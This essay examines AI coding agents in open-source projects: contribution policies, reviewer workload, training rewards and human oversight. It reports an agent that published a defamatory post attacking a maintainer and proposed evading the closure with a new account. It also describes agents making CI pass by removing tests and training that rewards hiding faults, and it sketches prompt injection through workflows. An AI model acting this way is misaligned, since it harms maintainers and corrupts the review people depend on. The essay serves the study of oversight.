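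About 30 to 40 minutes after the pull request was closed, the agent published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of insecurity and discrimination. It had looked up his earlier contributions for the post. The agent then linked to the post on the pull request and wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder." It also suggested closing the pull request and reopening it from a different account. Later it apologised, and the maintainers locked the thread after more than 180 comments.

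The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously that month and called it a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. He said he had neither ordered the blog post nor read it before it appeared. Nobody can verify this, and Shambaugh argues that it matters little because the agent wrote the post either way. It matters more for Matplotlib's rule, which depends on a person reading what an agent produces. If his account is true, the operator didn't review even a post attacking a named individual.

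The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to merge, whoever had submitted it. A reader of Shambaugh's post objected that a newcomer who took the issue would have wasted their time too, and that the project could have avoided the dispute by rejecting the change on its merits. Another reader answered that a person would at least have learned something from the review. Both points are fair, but the maintainers reached their technical verdict only after further discussion, and they would have had to spend that time on every agent's submission to reject each one on its merits.

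### Rules in popular projects

Matplotlib had a rule to apply. A participant in the OCaml discussion blamed some of the confusion there on the lack of one, and most projects lack one too. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 GitHub repositories with the most stars. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found guidelines that mention AI in 19 of 145 repositories, or 13%.

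*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) extended the first study to 2,000 popular projects and added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations, for a total of 281. The results of the two studies are similar:

| Share of policies that | Hora and Robbes (118 policies) | *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (281 policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI | 78% | 83.3% |
| Require human involvement | 74% | 67.3% |
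| Require disclosure of AI use | 51% | 48.8% |
| Hold the human contributor accountable | n/a | 43.4% |

The small differences between the columns aren't evidence of a trend, because the larger sample includes different projects and its definitions of some requirements may differ. For example, its figure for human involvement covers only policies that demand a "high level" of it.

Few projects explicitly oppose AI. Hora and Robbes found 26 policies that discourage it, which is 22% of the policies but only 2.6% of the 1,000 repositories. A policy that discourages AI doesn't always ban it. Far more projects have no written position, and their maintainers decide case by case.

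The usual policy therefore allows AI only if a person takes part. Between 62 and 88 of the 92 permissive policies in the smaller study require this, depending on how the categories overlap. LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, is typical. In 2025 it accepted AI contributions if the contributor understood the code before submitting it for review, as *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* describes. In January 2026 it adopted a "human in the loop" policy that also prohibits AI tools on good first issues, according to Longterm Wiki.

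Fewer than half of the 281 policies explicitly make the contributor accountable. The others may omit this because it seemed too obvious to write down, but the case of the AI agent MJ Rathbun is a reason to state it. Even an explicit rule would have been difficult to apply to that agent, because nobody could identify its owner at the time.

Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, studied the reasons behind such policies. They argue that AI makes it easier to produce code, documentation, issue reports and even review comments, which disrupts the signals maintainers use to judge a contributor's effort, competence and accountability. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) has evidence that one such signal, the length of a pull request's description, is losing its value. Newcomers' descriptions grew 57% longer over the period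 it covers, with a sharp change in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. Merged and unmerged pull requests didn't differ significantly in description length.

### Reviewer attention as a commons

Many of these rules are based on the argument that code reviewers' time is a scarce, shared resource. The classic example of such a commons is a village pasture, where each herder gains by grazing one more animal, but everyone loses when the grass runs out.

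AI agents change the incentives for contributing. Suppose a fix takes a contributor five hours to write and a maintainer 40 minutes to review. The contributor will only write it if it seems likely to be useful. With an agent, writing the same fix takes five minutes. Even if projects merge only one in ten such fixes, the contributor spends 50 minutes per merged fix, which may still seem worthwhile, while maintainers spend 400 minutes reviewing the ten submissions. Contributors can cause this without malice, because each sees only the time they spend themselves.

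Baltes and colleagues found complaints of this kind in 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI content. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, friction in review was one of the study's three main themes, and the study describes contributors' gains as shifting the burden of checking the work to reviewers and maintainers. Posts about "AI slop" come from people who are unhappy with it, so they are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is.

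Contributors also seem to worry more about other people's AI-generated code than their own. In a survey for *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), respondents' concern about others' AI-generated code averaged 3.9, clearly above neutral, while concern about their own averaged 3.1, which wasn't distinguishable from neutral. Contributors who see their own submissions as exceptions may have little reason to hold back.

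Reviewers can refuse to review AI-generated contributions, but refusing has drawbacks. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its reward programme for security reports after a flood of poor AI-generated ones. Talk Python's *AI contributions and maintainer load in open source* recounts how Jazzband, a group that maintained popular Python packages, began to wind down.

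The shared pool of review time can also grow, because some newcomers eventually become reviewers. This is a good reason to spend an hour helping a beginner with a change that a maintainer could make in ten minutes, as Matplotlib does with the issues it reserves for newcomers. Spending an hour correcting an unattended agent does not help train a future reviewer.

The argument is much weaker when maintainers run the agents themselves, because the same people benefit and do the reviewing. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes maintainers on CPAN, the main archive of Perl software, who use AI to analyse issues and draft pull requests. Their written policy is that a human maintainer reviews every pull request before merging it, whether a person or an AI drafted it. The maintainers chose this workload, but it averages about 27 pull requests a day, which may limit how thorough each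 review can be.

### Evidence of a heavier burden

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz and colleagues (2026) calculated the 18.18% fall in one-time contributors' merge rate by comparing pull requests in the year after AI adoption with a projection of what would have happened without it.

The 294 repositories together received an estimated 520 or so extra pull requests a week, or about 27,000 over the year. This averages fewer than two a week per repository, though some projects probably received far more. Whether two more a week are a burden depends on the project and on how long each takes to review.

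The extra submissions can't by themselves explain the fall in one-time contributors' merge rate. These contributors submitted 5.84% more pull requests than expected. If projects had rejected every extra one and treated the rest as before, the merge rate would have fallen by only

1 − 1/1.0584 ≈ 5.5%

The actual fall was more than three times as large. Multiplying the higher volume by the lower merge rate gives

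1.0584 × (1 − 0.1818) ≈ 0.87

so projects seem to have merged about 13% fewer changes from one-time contributors than they otherwise would have, despite receiving more. (This treats the weekly averages as totals, so it is only approximate.)

The totals can't separate the effect of worse submissions from the effect of stricter maintainers. If maintainers did become stricter with strangers, some of the people who lost out had probably never used AI.

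These figures measure what happened after AI adoption, not after a project restricted AI. They are evidence that there is a problem for policies to solve, but not that any particular policy solves it.

GDAL is a library for reading and converting maps and satellite images. In April 2026, GDAL maintainer Even Rouault declared the project's policy on AI tools a failed experiment (Rouault 2026, *AI/LLM tool policy*). He wrote that he could no longer cope mentally with reviewing AI-generated changes and expected to stop. He said the project would have to revise its policy if nobody else with the authority to merge wanted to take over.

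The following month, in *RFC111 AI/LLM tool policy*, Rouault gave an example of what had gone wrong. An AI-generated change used intrinsics, which are functions that give a programmer direct access to fast processor instructions. The code forced each number into the range from 0 to 255, then called an instruction that does the same thing. The results would have been correct, but the extra step wasted time in code meant to be fast. Rouault had missed it during the review, and he was angry with himself as well as with the code.

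A rule that a person must review AI code wouldn't have prevented this, because a person did review the code. Conditional policies let in more code and rely on somebody having the energy to read it properly. One maintainer's exhaustion illustrates this weakness but doesn't prove that such policies fail in general.

### Good work that a ban would exclude

A ban removes that load, but it also turns away useful changes that projects would otherwise merge. *On Autopilot?* compared merge rates for contributors with and without ownership of a project's code, which roughly means having written an established share of it. For contributors without ownership, projects merged 84.8% of AI-assisted pull requests and 78.4% of purely human ones.

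The pattern was the reverse for contributors with the most ownership, at about 73% with AI and 89.7% without. These differences don't establish that AI improves outsiders' work or worsens insiders' work, because the AI-assisted group was much smaller (1,797 contributors compared with 24,000) and people may choose different tasks when they use an agent. Some outsiders might also have made the same change by hand if AI had been banned, in which case the project would not have lost those contributions.

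Others might never have contributed without AI. In the survey for *From Conversation to Contribution*, 76% of respondents agreed that AI lowers the barriers to contributing, and 80% said it made them more comfortable about making a first contribution. These figures are rough, since both are consistent with a sample of only 25 people. The study didn't consistently find more people contributing after projects adopted AI, so greater confidence may not lead to many new contributors.

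AI let Reymont build a debugger that he "wouldn't have known how to implement" before. But his 13,000 lines stayed out of OCaml because no one was willing to review them, not because of a ban, and the maintainers would have faced the same lines under a permissive policy. Counting the good changes that a ban excludes therefore overstates the ban's harm, since a project without enough reviewers would have turned some of them away anyway.

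### Rules that depend on honesty

Bans and disclosure rules are also hard to enforce. A maintainer usually can't prove that AI wrote a patch, and contributors who intend to break the rule won't say they used AI.

*Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* describes a newcomer to LLVM who had written elsewhere that they were using AI, that the code was "of terrible quality" and that their latest pull request had more than 100 comments. The pull request didn't mention AI, and LLVM's rules at the time didn't require it to. The reviewers had spent hours on the change without knowing that the contributor was using AI.

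A disclosure rule might have helped there, but only if the newcomer had followed it. In *Rejecting AI-generated code*, a later discussion on the OCaml forum, one maintainer complained about contributors who hide their use of AI. The maintainer also described a contributor who rebased a whole pull request (rebuilt its commits on top of newer code) mid-review, so the review had to start again. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* includes a draft disclosure format that software can read. This would make disclosure easier for people who are already willing, but it can't detect AI use that people don't disclose.

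An unenforceable rule can still be worth having because it deters people who care what the maintainers want, and it lets a maintainer close an obvious case with one sentence instead of a technical argument. Shambaugh's closing comment was one sentence long. The 180 comments that followed were a much larger burden, but an agent attacking the maintainer is not the normal response to a closed pull request.

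Rules about contributors' conduct partly avoid the problem of proving that AI wrote the code. Maintainers can't establish who wrote it, but they can ask the contributor questions about it and close the pull request if the contributor doesn't answer. However, this takes reviewers' time, which a ban saves.

### Limits on who may open a pull request

Projects can also restrict who contributes, rather than whether contributors use AI. According to *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026), some projects now refuse all outside contributions and others are quick to ban people who misbehave. In February 2026 GitHub published its plans to help maintainers, which wide-midnight-78598 (2026), a user of the chat for the build tool Pants, greeted as GitHub "finally opening up PR controls".

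Banning individual accounts does little to stop AI agents. MJ Rathbun's account was ten days old when it submitted the Matplotlib change, and its owner could have replaced it in minutes. A rule that only contributors the project has already approved can open pull requests is much harder to evade, because a new account starts without permission. The platform can enforce this rule automatically, and nobody has to guess whether AI wrote the code.

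The drawback is that it treats careful newcomers the same as careless AI agents. Newcomers have to earn approval some other way, perhaps by discussing an issue first. That would have suited the OCaml maintainers, who wanted discussion before code, but it would deter someone who only wants to fix a typo.

An approved list would also leave part of the extra load in place, because many repeat contributors would presumably be on it. Afroz and colleagues found that repeat contributors submitted 6.91% more pull requests than expected after AI adoption and had a smaller share of them merged. The increase was slightly larger than among one-time contributors.

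## Designing human oversight of coding agents around these findings

Rules about who may open a pull request control how many changes reach reviewers. Teams that use coding agents must also decide what to conclude from a rejection, how much human attention each change should get, and what a contributor has to supply before review starts. Researchers have tested some possible answers, while others are only proposals.

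### Merges and rejections as training signals

Companies that build coding agents need a measure of success to compare and train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes behaviour that received a high reward more likely. Merge decisions look like a convenient reward because they are plentiful and come from people who know the code.

Suppose a company collects 100 rejected pull requests and labels all of them as agent failures. If they divide like the sample that Peralta and colleagues read, about 36 are agent failures, 31 have a workflow cause such as duplication, and 33 have no known cause. The label is then wrong for between 31 and 64 of them, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were the agent's fault. Both figures may be too high, because some of the 31 pull requests with a workflow cause timed out and could have contained faulty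 code.

These errors would also distort comparisons between agents. In the same sample, the label would be wrong for at least 45% of Devin's rejections but only 17% of Codex's. Merges are imperfect labels too, because when a reviewer repairs a change and then merges it, the agent gets credit for the reviewer's work.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, tested a finer signal. They split 38,241 real conversations with coding agents into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent reported that it had finished. Where they could trace code to a segment, they calculated how much of it lasted:

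code survival = the segment's lines that remain in the final merged change / all lines the segment added or modified

If an agent writes 100 lines and 40 remain after the user's corrections, code survival is 0.4. The whole segment would count as a success under a merge label.

The researchers then trained critics, models that read the record of an agent's work and predict whether it succeeded. They measured the critics by AUC, the probability that a critic ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Critics trained on code survival reached 0.69, compared with 0.58 for those trained on merges. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on real outcomes.

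Code survival is still an incomplete measure, because only 4% of the segments had a survival label and a duplicate function counts as fully surviving if nobody notices it.

Many training sets instead use tests as the reward, which has the weakness that METR's maintainers exposed. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) explains that a task usually qualifies if the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them, but this doesn't show that the tests reject wrong fixes. When the researchers added tests that caught a quarter of the wrongly rewarded fixes, the training reward fell by 13 points. But when they used the same added tests to re-grade patches from a comparison run, that run's reward fell by about as much, so the drop seems to reflect stricter grading rather than a change in the agent.

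Another approach is to rank the patches that pass, since some add needless complexity or change code outside the task. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) uses an AI grader to inspect these patches and gives more reward to the better ones. Compared with pass-or-fail rewards, this raised pass rates late in training on one benchmark and used fewer tokens. Those gains don't establish that maintainers would prefer the code.

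### Recording why a pull request closed

Projects could reduce the uncertainty by asking whoever closes a pull request to pick a reason from a short list, such as superseded, unwanted, too large, faulty or never meant for merging. This is only a proposal, but it would let a company that trains agents treat each case differently:

- A functional defect would count against the agent's code.
- A duplicate would count against the agent only if the competing pull request was already open when it started, because a search would then have found it.
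- A change that is too large would count against the way the agent divided the work, even if every line is correct.
- An experiment that nobody intended to merge wouldn't count at all.

Choosing a reason takes a few seconds, but reviewers are already short of time, and some will pick the first option on the list or the politest one. A compulsory question could produce wrong answers that look reliable, which would be worse than blanks. It would be safer to make the question optional and to label unexplained outcomes as uncertain, as Peralta and colleagues do.

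A recorded reason would also not show which of the agent's many steps caused the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which describes practical experience with rewards for coding agents, treats this as a key unsolved difficulty. It adds that developers still mostly extract user feedback from logs long after the agent did the work.

### How an agent could learn to look acceptable

Training an agent on reviewer approval rewards whatever makes approval more likely, which includes hiding faults as well as avoiding them. Suppose 60 of every 100 changes an agent makes are sound, and reviewers approve all 60 but also miss the faults in 10 of the other 40. Projects then merge 70 changes, 10 of them faulty.

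If an agent submits 100 changes, 60 sound and 40 faulty, and reviewers accept all the sound ones but miss the faults in a quarter of the rest, projects merge 70. One round of training might raise the number of sound changes to 70, in which case projects merge about 78 if reviewers still miss a quarter of the faulty ones. A different round of training might leave the code no better but make its faults harder to see. If reviewers then miss 20 of the 40 faulty changes, projects merge 80. A reward based on merges favours the second agent, although its code has not improved and twice as many faulty changes get through as before training.

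If reviewers more often approve changes that come with a confident description or a test that runs the code without checking much, training will reinforce those features, even if the agent has no intention to deceive.

GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that some agents get failing CI to pass by removing tests, skipping the style check, or adding a few characters to a command so that it always reports success. The guide advises reviewers to block any change that weakens CI until someone justifies it, but doesn't estimate how common the problem is.

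One possible safeguard is to base part of the reward on a check that doesn't depend on the original approval. For example, an expert could review a random sample of merged changes some months later without seeing the agents' descriptions. Such reviews would be slow and expensive, so they could cover only a small share of the changes.

### Redundant code that passes review

Approval can also miss faults that don't affect how a program behaves today. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how often new functions resemble ones that a project already has. (This is a different team from the one that recorded reviewers' brain activity.)

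They used a model that converts each function into a vector, or list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes should have vectors pointing in similar directions. For each pull request, they compared every new function f with every existing function g and kept the closest match:

redundancy score = max over f and g of cos(v(f), v(g))

Here v(f) is the vector for f, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The researchers used another tool to exclude functions that the author had only moved or renamed.

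Across 617 pull requests to crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, the score averaged 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for humans, a ratio of 1.87. More conventional measures hardly differed between the two groups. Across popular Python projects, agents added about 24 lines of code per file and humans about 23, and both rarely made highly complex additions.

The score records only the closest match, so the ratio doesn't mean that agents duplicated 87% more code. A pull request with many new functions also has more chances to score highly than one with a single function. Both averages are low for a best match across a whole project, perhaps because many pull requests added no functions and scored zero. If so, part of the gap reflects how often agents add functions. crewAI is only one project, and others could differ.

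Huang and colleagues used a model trained on general English to classify the emotions in human comments from a wider set of 3,858 Python pull requests. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on human changes more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. They conclude that reviewers overlook redundancy in AI code because the code looks plausible.

The data don't test this conclusion, because the paper doesn't connect the redundancy of a change with the comments on that change. Reviewers can also object without emotion. The comment "Use rootedParentOf util function" would presumably count as neutral, even though the reviewer who wrote it had spotted redundant code. GitHub overstates the result further when it claims that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agents' code, since the study measured the wording of comments, not how reviewers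 felt.

The paper is still reasonable evidence that agents added more look-alike functions in one project, and projects can't rely on approval to catch them. GitHub suggests searching the project whenever an agent adds a helper function and requiring the author to consolidate any duplicates before the merge. Otherwise, agents may find the duplicate later and copy it again. GitHub's plan for a ten-minute review allows about two minutes for this search.

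### Review time when output doubles

Reviewers may not have ten minutes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind SWE-Gate) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

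Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. The study's main estimate, which adjusts for changes that affected everyone in a given month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

If reviewing time had stayed fixed for each developer, the time available per pull request would have fallen to

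1 / 2.09 ≈ 0.48

of its earlier level, so a 30-minute review would have shrunk to about 14 minutes. The changes also became longer. Lines changed per developer rose about 2.4 times, so the time per line would have fallen by nearly 60%.

At the company He et al. studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests on average. The researchers didn't measure review time in minutes.

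| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These shares understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number that no human other than the author reviewed rose from about 11 to 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65.

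The share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%, though the researchers describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Because output also doubled, this implies that unmerged pull requests per developer rose from about two a month to between six and seven. Some of the most recent ones may still have been open, and the paper doesn't classify the reasons pull requests went unmerged.

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. In the week after an AI-labelled change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs.

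These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues conclude, but they can't rule out a slower decline. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and a duplicate function may go unnoticed for years. The merge rate is even less informative, because the company changed how it decides what to merge.

Careful review didn't get faster. In 2026, the slowest tenth of merged changes with a written human comment took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge, compared with about 63 hours before output rose. The company shortened its overall queue by letting more changes bypass those reviewers.

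The setting was also unusually favourable, with reviewers on the payroll and no limit on spending for AI tools. But human review is sparse elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* reports that 79.0% of merged AI-assisted pull requests had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations working on AI, found that human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes. AI-written changes were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a formal human review. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

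He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth alongside output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. A team could also limit how many agent pull requests each person has open at once. Both are proposals, and the limit would reduce the extra output the company wanted.

### Agreement and context before the agent starts

When reviewers explain a rejection, the reason is often that the project didn't need or want the change. These rejections are easiest to prevent before anyone writes code, when a maintainer can confirm that the project wants the change and that nobody else is working on it, and can say roughly how it should work. Joel Reymont would probably have learned from a short discussion that no OCaml maintainer was willing to look after his debugger.

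Even when a project agrees that a task is worth doing, reviewers may reject the code for other reasons. In METR's blind review, the projects had wanted every issue fixed, but maintainers still turned down many of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Maintainers would have to read and answer proposals, which AI can produce as quickly as it produces code. For a typo, the discussion would take longer than the fix. A rule that only requires a link to an issue would also be easy to satisfy, because an agent can open the issue itself just before the pull request.

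Links are a poor guide to which agents' work gets merged. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) found links in 80.7% of Copilot's pull requests and 1.0% of Codex's, but projects merge Codex's work almost twice as often as Copilot's. Developers often inspect Codex's work before posting it, so this comparison doesn't show that agreement is useless.

A team can address poor fit with a project's design and conventions by putting its conventions in a file that the agent reads before each task. SWE-Gate comes close to testing this. When the task stated the requirements, GPT-5.5 violated fewer of them, but the weaker models fixed fewer bugs. Each task tested only one requirement, while a real file might contain a hundred, and the agent would have to recognise which ones apply.

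Somebody has to keep the agents' instruction file current, since an outdated rule will mislead every agent that reads it. General advice such as "follow existing conventions" is of little use on its own. Specific corrections from past reviews, such as the name of a function that agents keep rewriting, would probably help more.

### Limits on the size of a change

Size limits are meant to reduce the effort of reviewing. GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a smaller pull request if the diff touches more than five unrelated files, or if they can't describe its purpose in one sentence. It doesn't report testing either rule. The comparison by Ehsani and colleagues found only a weak association between size and rejection, so limits may save reviewers' time without raising merge rates much.

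Splitting a change creates more pull requests to track and more CI runs. A reviewer who sees one piece at a time may also miss a flaw in the overall design. An agent can meet a 300-line limit by cutting 3,000 lines into ten pieces that make sense only together. A rule that each pull request must have a single purpose is harder to evade, but a person has to judge whether each one meets it.

A company that counts merged pull requests gives its developers another reason to split them into smaller ones. He et al. checked for such splitting and found that the share of pull requests with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, the opposite of what splitting would cause.

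### Evidence matched to the risk

Passing CI is reasonable evidence that a small cleanup works, but weak evidence that a change to security code does. Projects could ask for further evidence when a change is of a kind their ordinary tests don't check well. This would help reviewers find functional defects, and would also help with changes they put off because nobody has shown that they work.

For a bug fix, GitHub suggests requiring a new test that fails on the old code. In the leap-year example, the test would use 29 February, crash before the fix and pass after it. For a refactoring, the contributor could run the old and new functions on the same inputs, including the year 1500. A claimed speed-up should come with a measurement of the program's main workload.

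This takes contributors time, and reviewers still have to judge whether the evidence is relevant. A test can fail on the old code and still check only the easiest case. Agents can also very easily produce something that looks like evidence, and VeeReview illustrates how hard it is to measure the difference between that and real evidence.

Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects and similar dates. Their tool checked whether four kinds of work came with suitable evidence:

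- a stated requirement, with evidence that the change meets it;
- a change in the system's behaviour, with a test of the whole system;
- a change to how parts of the program connect, with a test of the connection;
- a change to the code's logic, with a unit test, which checks one small part of a program.

A language model judged the first three. A fixed rule decided the fourth from the files changed and the names of existing test files.

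In the tool's results, agents' changes had matching evidence more often than people's, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The gap was 16 to 18 percentage points for the three kinds of evidence that the model judged and 6.1 points for the fourth. Agents also linked issues and included tests more often than people did. Adjusting for those differences and for size reduced the first three gaps to between 6.8 and 10.8 points and the fourth to −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

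The tool also failed the researchers' accuracy test, which required 80% agreement with human labels. Agreement ranged from 4% to 60%, depending on the kind of evidence. The two people who supplied the labels agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.154). When the researchers reran the tool on the same changes, its result differed in 25% of comparisons.

The study therefore can't establish whether agents or people supply better evidence. It suggests that a language model may rate evidence higher when it is well presented, and that "adequate evidence" is too vague a requirement even for human judges. It is safer to ask for a specific test that a machine can run on both versions of the code.

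### A named owner

Assigning a named owner to a code change addresses the problem of changes that nobody will answer for. Support for this measure comes mainly from surveys, such as the one by Rahman and colleagues.

The owner has to read the code, answer questions and repair faults after the merge, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. Requiring an owner also rules out agents that work unattended. The owner's work grows with the number of changes. In April 2026, the average developer at the company that He and colleagues studied opened about 2.5 pull requests per active day, and few people could remember the details of that many changes for long.

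Naming an owner guarantees very little by itself. The AI-written OCaml files named Mark Shinwell as an author, although he hadn't written them for that pull request. An owner can also paste each reviewer's question into the agent and post its reply without understanding either. Reviewers could ask why the code takes one approach rather than another, but a fluent answer may also come from an agent. A record of returning to fix earlier changes is harder to fake, though newcomers don't have one.

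### AI review before human review

An AI review can catch small defects and style problems before a person reviews the change. GitHub, which sells an AI review tool called Copilot code review, recommends AI review as "a prerequisite, not a replacement" for human review. It reports that the tool has processed more than 60 million reviews, but that figure measures use rather than quality.

He and colleagues studied a company whose experience is the closest thing to a trial, although there was no control group. AI review expanded to most pull requests and the share of changes that were reverted did not rise, but AI review replaced some human review. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

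The human reviews that remained became more superficial. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, while others may have approved it as a formality because the AI tool had raised no objection.

Someone also has to read and dismiss the reviewing model's false alarms. The model may miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code, particularly if both come from the same company. A team could check for this by having people review a random sample of changes without seeing the AI tool's verdicts, then comparing their verdicts with the tool's.

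### Actions outside the submitted change

Code review covers the change an agent submits, but the agent can also do harm outside that change. While working on a small fix, an agent might delete files on its owner's computer or send a password to an outside service, and the fix could still be flawless. The agent MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh on a separate website, where Matplotlib's reviewers could not reject it.

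Some of these actions can happen before anyone reviews the code. GitHub describes automated workflows that copy text from a pull request into a prompt for an AI model and then run the model's output as a command. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. The resulting command runs with the workflow's permissions, so it can change the project if the workflow can.

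Reviewers can catch this weakness when someone adds the workflow to the project. GitHub recommends giving the workflow read-only access by default, keeping secrets away from the agent, and requiring a person's approval for any action that affects a live system. Similarly, a person has to press a button before CI runs on Copilot's pull requests.

Another option is to monitor the record of what an agent did. Wang and colleagues had an AI model label 24 behaviours and other signals in such records, including risky actions taken without permission. But the record usually stays with whoever ran the agent, so the maintainers who receive the pull request may never see it. Monitoring can also come too late, because closing a pull request doesn't restore deleted files or make a leaked password secret again.
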